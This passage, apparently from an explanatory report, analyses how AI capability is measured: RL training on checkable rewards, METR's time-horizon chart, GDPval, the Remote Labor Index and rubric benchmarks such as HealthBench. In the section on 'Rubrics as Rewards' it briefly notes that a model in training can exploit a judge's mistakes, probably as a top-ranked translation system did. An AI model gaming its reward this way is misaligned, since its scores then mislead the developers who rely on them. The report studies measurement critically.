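3. The training software adjusts the model to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.
4. The process repeats over a great many problems.

In a common version, the software compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. If *rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i* and *r̄* is the average, the attempt gets the advantage

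*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *r̄*.

The software then changes the model's parameters in the direction

Σ *Aᵢ* ∇ log π(*yᵢ*),

where π(*yᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to attempt *yᵢ*, and ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and plenty of them.

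The reward goes to the whole attempt. A solution that reaches the right number through a false step gets the same +0.75 as a sound one, and a clear explanation gets no more than a muddled one. Correct but unreadable manuscripts are roughly what one would expect from such training, but they don't prove that the training is the cause, since human mathematicians write unreadable papers too.

Training and benchmarks therefore tend to share a blind spot. The formula in the first section shows what this does to scores. Suppose again that 30 percent of the work in an occupation is scorable. Before training, a model succeeds on 60 percent of the scorable work and 45 percent of the rest. Training on checkable tasks raises these figures to 90 and 50 percent. The benchmark, which contains only scorable work, shows a gain of 30 points. The true gain is

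0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 5 = 12.5 points,

and the benchmark's overstatement has grown from 10.5 points to 28. If the training had helped equally with both kinds of work, the overstatement would have stayed the same. How much the bias grows depends on how far the gains carry over.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) draw on neuroscience to make a related point. They argue that AI's abilities are uneven because some mental functions, such as knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, are hard to infer from behaviour and so are missing from the training signal. Benchmarks mostly leave out these functions too.

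### Wei's law

Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, put the link between checking and training into a rule in July 2025. Under what Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, calls "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
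- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing.

Wei notes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to verify. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it makes people healthier would take years. Work done in advance can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good tests do the same for code.

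The programmer Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument that November. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he added that a model must be able to restart the task and attempt it many times, which he describes as whether an AI can "practice" it. A lawyer, for example, can't argue the same case before the same jury repeatedly, even if everyone agrees on who won.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved them. But he also remarks that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and that benchmarks without them would struggle to become popular. With few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, this evidence cannot show that models learn unverifiable tasks more slowly. It does support the weaker claim that models learn verifiable tasks quickly, as does the jump in PutnamBench scores since he wrote. Wei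 expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on verifiable tasks.

### Evidence that the gains carry over

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. They compared more than 20 open-weight models trained to reason, and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Imitating worked solutions often made it worse at other subjects, while the gains from reinforcement learning carried over fairly well. This is encouraging for RLVR, but the other subjects were mostly tested with automatically scored benchmarks, so the result shows transfer from one kind of checkable task to another.

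Developers can also extend the check with a rubric, as Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI did in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A model judge marks each answer against the rubric, and the weighted total becomes the reward. A medical answer might earn points for naming the likely cause and for telling the patient when to see a doctor. On a set of health questions, this worked better than training on a single overall mark from the judge. Rubrics can reward qualities that an answer key ignores (see "Professional work judged by people and by rubrics"), but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as probably happened with the translation system that topped WMT's automatic ranking.

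*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) may provide the strongest evidence for transfer. It measures part of what researchers call taste. A model is given a fixed problem in AI research and decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code. The score depends only on the result the experiments lead to, so nobody has to judge whether an experiment was a good idea.

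The study covers eight tasks, each with a budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Their measure is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time,

where both times are what it takes to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37, and the figure for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

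Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify, with scoring that usually took less than ten minutes. To see how much this mattered, they made versions of four tasks in which the model had no access to the scoring rule or to any scores. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, so both models lost at least half their efficiency. But the newer model was 8 times as efficient as the older one with the score and about 9.5 times as efficient without it, so it kept its full advantage. Four tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and even the drop was not statistically significant, but the result still counts against the view that progress is confined to work with a visible score.

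None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did the human submissions. Most of the model submissions tuned or combined known methods. The tasks evidently didn't require invention, so they can't show whether models are worse at it than people.

### The gap that remains

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which is a large part of research taste. Two other studies suggest that models are weaker at this. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. They found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of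 the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers and 50 percent for random guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that the researchers felt strongly about, because a benchmark needs labels that people agree on. The benchmark therefore leaves out the closest decisions, which are perhaps the most important. METR has had similar trouble with tasks that call for judgement (see "The time horizon and the tasks it could not include").

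*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tests agents that choose their own research questions. Two AI reviewers scored five of the resulting papers out of 5. Their averages were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.3 and 2.0 for clarity. AI reviewers may not judge novelty reliably, but the pattern resembles what mathematicians reported about OpenAI's manuscripts.

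In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They accept that AI is improving quickly, but they object to forecasts that it will soon automate its own research. Those forecasts rest mostly on tasks where a program can check success.

Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model credits. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and dropped their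 most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half their credits unspent.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. But a second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, statistically indistinguishable from the best human attempts. The same model could thus run experiments about as efficiently as an expert when it had a score to raise, but could not produce a publishable paper when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Wei's conditions would predict this, since an expert who needs days to review one paper cannot supply the millions of rewards that training uses.

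These results are much better evidence that a chasm exists than that it is growing. Showing growth would require measuring both kinds of work at two dates, and Kirgis and colleagues tested models from a single period. The TasteVal runs without a score give no sign that the gap widened between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, and METR's code reviews did not establish that it widened either. But both used tasks that were already fixed, so neither included the decisions the agents handled worst. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers.

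## The time horizon and the tasks it could not include

A benchmark score means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are, and it stops being informative once the benchmark saturates. In March 2025, METR proposed the time horizon, a measure meant to avoid both problems by expressing a model's ability as a length of human working time. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's chart of the horizon since 2019 has become some of the best-known evidence on the speed of AI progress, and forecasters extend its trend line to predict when AI could do months of work unaided. But the original chart includes only tasks that a program could score.

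### From human times to a curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, nearly all in software or machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

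Most of these times come from professionals with about five years' experience, who spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's official length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. One very slow person raises a geometric mean less than they would raise an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Their formula is equivalent to

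*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting software picks the *h* and β that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the ratio *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, whatever the value of β.

Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50 percent at one-hour tasks and 20 percent at four-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits these results exactly. At 15 minutes, for example, *t*/*h* is 1/4, and 1/(1 + 1/4) is 0.8. The model's 50 percent horizon is one hour and its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes.

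Requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent made the time horizons in METR's data four to six times shorter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50 percent a low bar and notes that reliability has been the main weakness of these systems. He would prefer figures for 95 or 99 percent, but Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure success rates that high with any confidence.

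The 50 percent horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 percent range of 166 to 240 days). The 80 percent horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than the horizon of any particular model, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together.

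### What automatic scoring kept out

METR acknowledged five ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph*, a highly critical essay. The first is automatic scoring, whose constraints "tend to reduce task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments". The tasks also involve no other agents to work with or compete against, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, seldom punish a single mistake, and take place in an environment that doesn't change while the model works. A manager deciding which of two features to drop before a deadline would face most of the difficulties that these tasks leave out.

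Kwa and colleagues tried to find out how much this mattered by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is fairly good evidence that moderate messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. But a program scored even the messiest tasks, so the test cannot show what happens on work that no program can score.

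Time horizons can also differ greatly between kinds of task that are all easy to score automatically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks and found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software was improving more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

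### The trial that seemed to disagree

In the same year, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on issues in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19 percent longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* presents the slowdown alongside the chart of rising time horizons.

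This looks odd, because the trial issues that METR later gave to an agent had taken the developers only 1.3 hours on average, and the best models of the time had horizons of one to two hours. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured human time differently. METR had also tested models on issues from its own codebase, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio held in the trial, an issue that took a maintainer 1.3 hours would have taken a contractor 6.5 to 23 hours, well beyond the horizon of any model then available.

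Stricter standards probably contributed too. In METR's patch reviews, the average success rate was about 58 percent when judged by unit tests but only 33 percent when judged by maintainers, after normalising. Under the formula above, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)^β. The odds fall from 1.38 to 0.49 when maintainers judge the patches, which shortens the horizon by a factor of about 2.8 if β is 1, and by more if the curve is flatter.

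The 19 percent slowdown applies to experts using the tools of early 2025, and is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026 METR released a second suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR (2026) found the same 196-day doubling time over the whole period as with the old suite, though it kept the old estimates for the three earliest models. Recent progress looked faster, at about tenfold a year according to the commentary, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

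The new suite soon proved too easy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence about where it would begin to fail. In its progress report for that month, METR described the suite as nearly saturated. A few months later, the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours.

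Human completion times are also less reliable for longer tasks, since few people will spend a week on a test. Witkin complains that METR's sample of people was already small and biased. But most errors in the human times shift the level of the line without changing its slope, so his conclusion that the chart shows almost nothing goes too far. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger who posts as ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might affect the slope.

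Equal steps on the chart may also not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

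### Tasks that call for judgement

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the first suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

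Newsroom America attributes a doubling time of four months to the original chart. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019. Among models from 2024, they found a doubling every 143 days, which is much closer to four months.

Two of the new tasks come from METR's own work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reported that the staff found none of them useful, though press accounts disagree on whether the number was zero. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

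The 2025 rules excluded these kinds of task. A program can check that a proposed evaluation runs, but deciding whether METR would learn anything new from it requires a slow, holistic judgement. The result also depends on how strict the judges are, as it did in the patch reviews, so it would help to know how many evaluations designed by outside researchers METR's staff would have found useful. Scoring philosophical arguments has a different weakness, because it requires an agreed standard in a subject where experts often disagree.

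Even so, the two results agree with the studies of research taste in which models were barely better than chance at choosing between proposals. The results also suggest that the speed-up in the main chart may not be general. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to verify. This would not be surprising, because developers train directly on answers that a program can check. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called METR's new tasks a welcome change but thought that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

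### Work inside the companies

AI companies can see how their own staff use agents on real work, and in September 2026 OpenAI began to publish such data. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent read records of what researchers had asked coding agents to do and judged whether each agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but researchers had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

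OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, gives success rates for agents working on their own. The last two rows below are calculated from the formula above, using the midpoint of each time band on a logarithmic scale.

| Tasks estimated to take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
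| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, in line with METR's chart, while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. Each curve has only two points, so the 80 percent figures are extrapolations well outside the data and could easily be wrong.

The tasks also changed between March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Researchers could equally have given better agents harder jobs, which would make the progress look smaller than it was.

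OpenAI's data come from real tasks, but they also leave out some work that is hard to score. The September report covers only tasks for which the classifier could find a "ground truth" outcome, and excludes those with uncertain results. If a researcher asked an agent to suggest a project direction and nobody could tell whether the suggestion was good, the task would presumably not appear in the success rates.

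Other companies publish less or use different measures. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself made some of the ratings, so the figure is not comparable with OpenAI's.

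### How much of the thirtyfold gap is real

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's chart implies horizons 33 and 41 times longer for the two companies' models. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and says that benchmarks favour "cut and dry" tasks because success has to be mechanically checkable.

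Naam's longer figures are projections. METR had not measured the models, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In past data, the 80 percent horizon doubled with each five-point rise in the index. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives a projected horizon of 8.8 hours for OpenAI's models. The longest 80 percent horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which would make the gap 15-fold. That is likely to be too low, because OpenAI's October models were newer and probably better than Mythos Preview, but the 33-fold figure depends on extending the trend beyond the range that METR's tasks covered.

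Vague requests and faulty tools could greatly shorten the time horizon at 80 percent success. If one request in ten is bound to fail, the agent must succeed at 0.8/0.9, or 89 percent, of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. That raises the required odds of success from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, which halves the horizon if β is 1. If one request in five were bound to fail, the agent could reach 80 percent only by succeeding at all the rest. At 50 percent success, having one request in ten bound to fail shortens the horizon by only a fifth.

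Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, so they cannot explain the 33-fold gap unless his allowance was too small. He does not describe the Google figure as adjusted, which may be partly why its gap is larger. In the table, the long tasks alone imply an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, but OpenAI's reported figure was lower, which suggests that its agents do fail at short tasks more often than the curve for long ones would predict.

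A comparison at 50 percent success is less sensitive to these problems. If OpenAI's models have a projected 80 percent horizon of 8.8 hours, METR's usual ratio of four to six between the 50 and 80 percent horizons gives a 50 percent horizon of 35 to 53 hours. That is 16 to 24 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data, with no allowance for vague requests. The gap is still large, but a good part of Naam's factor of 33 comes from the success rate he chose.

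The difference between expert and general completion times could be the largest part of what remains. Naam accepts that it might account for a factor of up to ten, and METR's own comparison of contractors and maintainers gave 5 to 18. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 18 and by 5 leaves between 1.8 and 6.6. The gap at 50 percent success shrinks to between about 1 and 5. A stricter standard of success, like the one that cut the horizon by a factor of 2.8 in the patch reviews, could explain much of the rest. Fithian's result explains a little more, because 9 and 16 minutes both lie in the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models.

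All this assumes that OpenAI's estimates describe an expert's time, but its September report calls them only the estimated time a human would take. If the classifier estimated the time for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, the correction applies in full. If it estimated the time for a competent outsider, which is what METR's times describe, no correction is needed and most of the gap is real.

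It is hard to tell how much of this is due to scorability. If agents did badly mainly where success is hard to check, their results at OpenAI should show that pattern, but they don't show it very clearly. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though engineers can test such code quite thoroughly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69 percent for communication, where no program can mark the result, and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The communication tasks may have been shorter, or the classifier may have applied a lower standard to them. But these figures do not support the idea that difficulty of scoring is the main limit on agents in everyday research work.

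Naam's claim that the gap is growing rapidly also depends on which success rate is used. At 80 percent, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the projections, as he says. At 50 percent, it roughly kept up with METR's long-run trend, though not with the faster recent one. This combination would result if a growing share of requests failed for reasons unrelated to task length, or if researchers gave their agents harder tasks as they came to trust them.

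OpenAI could settle the question about completion times with fairly little work by having a group of its own researchers and a group of outside engineers do the same 50 delegated tasks. If the tasks took a researcher three hours on average, the researchers would need about 150 hours in total. The outside engineers might take 5 to 18 times as long, or 750 to 2,700 hours. The upper figure is about as long as the human attempts for METR's first suite took.

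## Professional work judged by people and by rubrics

Most professional work produces something like a report, a drawing or a contract, and a program cannot check whether a client would be happy with it. In October 2025, two benchmarks returned to using human judges for such work, an expense most of the field had avoided. Others use a model to score the work against a list of criteria written by experts.

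### Experts comparing work blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, these are the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

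For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other experts in the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work after seeing the request and any reference files. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert's work 47.6 percent of the time. By February 2026 the top figure was 74 percent, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). If two equally good experts tied 14 percent of the time, each would win 43 percent, and so would match or beat the other 57 percent of the time. The best model's 74 percent on these tasks was well above that.

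Patwardhan and colleagues had three experts mark each of three attempts at every public task, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so that is about a year's full-time work for one person, or somewhat less if the experts ranked several models' work in one sitting.

Two experts picked the same winner 71 percent of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to do the marking, and it agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. Tossing coins would produce 50 percent agreement, so the automatic grader was 16 points above chance and the experts were 21 points above it. By that measure, the grader did about three-quarters as well as the experts. Some of the disagreement between experts may be legitimate, since clients have different tastes.

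The experts noticed things that an answer key wouldn't cover. They tended to like Claude's layout and GPT-5's accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files visually, it stopped producing the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by about 5 points. A client would care about such flaws too, but Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI kept its judges from grading on superficial features alone.

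GDPval has no physical work and no tasks that require talking to anyone or depend on unwritten knowledge, private data or specialist software. Its instructions contain everything the model needs, whereas office workers often have to find out what their boss wants. Models did worse when they had less context. About 5 percent of the tasks also assume a date that has passed, so a model asked to forecast the energy market for early 2025 may now find the answer online.

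### What a reasonable client would accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses jobs that people had already done, most of them for paying clients. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work along with the briefs and files. They collected 550 projects, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633. One client wanted five short animations to advertise a set of earbuds, and another wanted furniture plans and a new bathroom design for an apartment.

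Three evaluators each read the brief, compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The majority decides the result. A single evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, so three take about 34 minutes per project, or about 137 hours per model for all 240 projects. This is far quicker than GDPval, largely because early AI work often had glaring faults, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal one.

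Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.9 percent of projects at random would agree just as often, because they would both reject a project 94.3 percent of the time (0.971²) and both accept it 0.1 percent of the time. The researchers' audits are better evidence. They rechecked every success, and two of them examined 50 random cases and found no good work that the evaluators had rejected. But 50 cases cannot rule out a wrongful rejection rate as high as 5.8 percent, more than twice the best model's success rate at the time, which was 2.5 percent.

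The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that need physical labour, a team or conversation with the client. They also excluded work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that a web browser can't display, such as desktop software. Brand and Burnham think this is why the index leans towards design, video and other multimedia work. Using human judges removed the need for an answer key, but the work still had to be something a person could inspect in one sitting. Mazeika and colleagues also left out most commercial writing, partly because models could already do much of it, and this made the index harder for AI.

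### From 6 projects to 99

Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that in the first results a panel of 40 judges accepted 2.5 percent of the work by the best agent, Manus. This was 6 of 240 projects, worth $1,720 in total, or $287 each, less than half the average. The figures below come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page and, for the last three rows, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The number of projects is calculated from the percentage.

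| Model | Share accepted | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, the margin of error on the last figure is about 6 points, so chance cannot explain the rise. Some of it comes from giving the agents more time, money and tools. The first agents generally had an hour and a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the later arrangements, which allow 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, close to the $200 the median project had cost a client.

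No one has published how often a second freelancer's work would pass the same test, but the rate would surely be below 100 percent. METR's maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human repairs they reviewed. If freelancers passed at that rate here, 41.3 percent would be about 61 percent of the human rate.

The centre also tried to calculate time horizons from the results but gave up, because the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. This suggests that the time a person needs for a task predicts its difficulty for models well in software but poorly across freelance work as a whole.

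A high score on separate projects does not make a model a satisfactory employee, either. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, six leading models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI is only one employer, but its result is compatible with RLI's, since few employers would keep someone whose work they had to reject more than half the time.

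### How a rubric is marked

A rubric uses experts' time more economically, because a model does the marking. OpenAI's HealthBench is a well-known example. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The marking has four steps:

1. A physician reads a conversation and lists what a good reply should include or avoid. Each criterion gets a number of points, which is negative for a harmful mistake.
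2. The model being tested writes a reply.
3. A model judge reads the reply and decides, one criterion at a time, whether it meets the description.
4. A program adds up the points and divides by the most that a reply could earn:

score = points earned / sum of all positive points.

Suppose a man writes that his chest hurts and his left arm is numb. The rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining that it could be a heart attack, 3 for telling him not to drive and 2 for plain language. It takes off 8 for advising him to wait. A reply that explains in plain language that it could be a heart attack and tells him not to drive, but suggests seeing his doctor in the morning, earns 5 + 2 + 3 − 8 = 2 points out of 20, or 10 percent. If the physician who wrote the rubric had not included the penalty for advising him to wait, the same reply would score 50 percent.

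This is similar to how BLEU reuses a translator's work, but a rubric is much more flexible than a reference translation because two very different replies can both earn full marks. A rubric also shows where a reply lost points, which a single overall mark does not.

However, averages can hide dangerous failures. The same survey reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably. The worst case matters more here than in most benchmarks because a patient gets only one reply.

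### Most of the criteria, few finished tasks

Partial credit can also make a model look closer to finishing a job than it is. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 91 tasks from four simulated office projects, each lasting several weeks. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months writing the tasks. A model might have to prepare a board presentation using facts scattered across spreadsheets, 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other.

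The grader first uses a rubric to check whether the work follows the instructions, uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusions. The grader then compares the work with another model's, first for the quality of its analysis and then for its presentation. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the rubric's criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only about three of the 91 tasks (3 percent).

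If a task has *k* criteria and a model meets each one independently with probability *p*, it meets them all with probability *p*ᵏ. With 20 criteria and a 90 percent chance on each, that is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. The model would need to meet 96.6 percent of the criteria to finish half its tasks without a mistake. Real failures tend to cluster in the same tasks, so more tasks are free of mistakes than this calculation predicts, but the gap between the share of criteria met and the share of tasks finished without a mistake can still be very large.

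Which figure is more useful depends on who finishes the work. If a person will revise the draft, a presentation that meets two-thirds of the criteria may save a lot of time. But if they don't know which criteria it misses, they will have to check everything. Computing for the test cost more than $31 per task with Fable 5, or over $2,800 for the whole set, and about four cents per task with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

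Anthropic's results for the current version show how much the rubric misses. The second column is an Elo rating, which combines all three parts of the marking. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a direct comparison.

| Model | Criteria met | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
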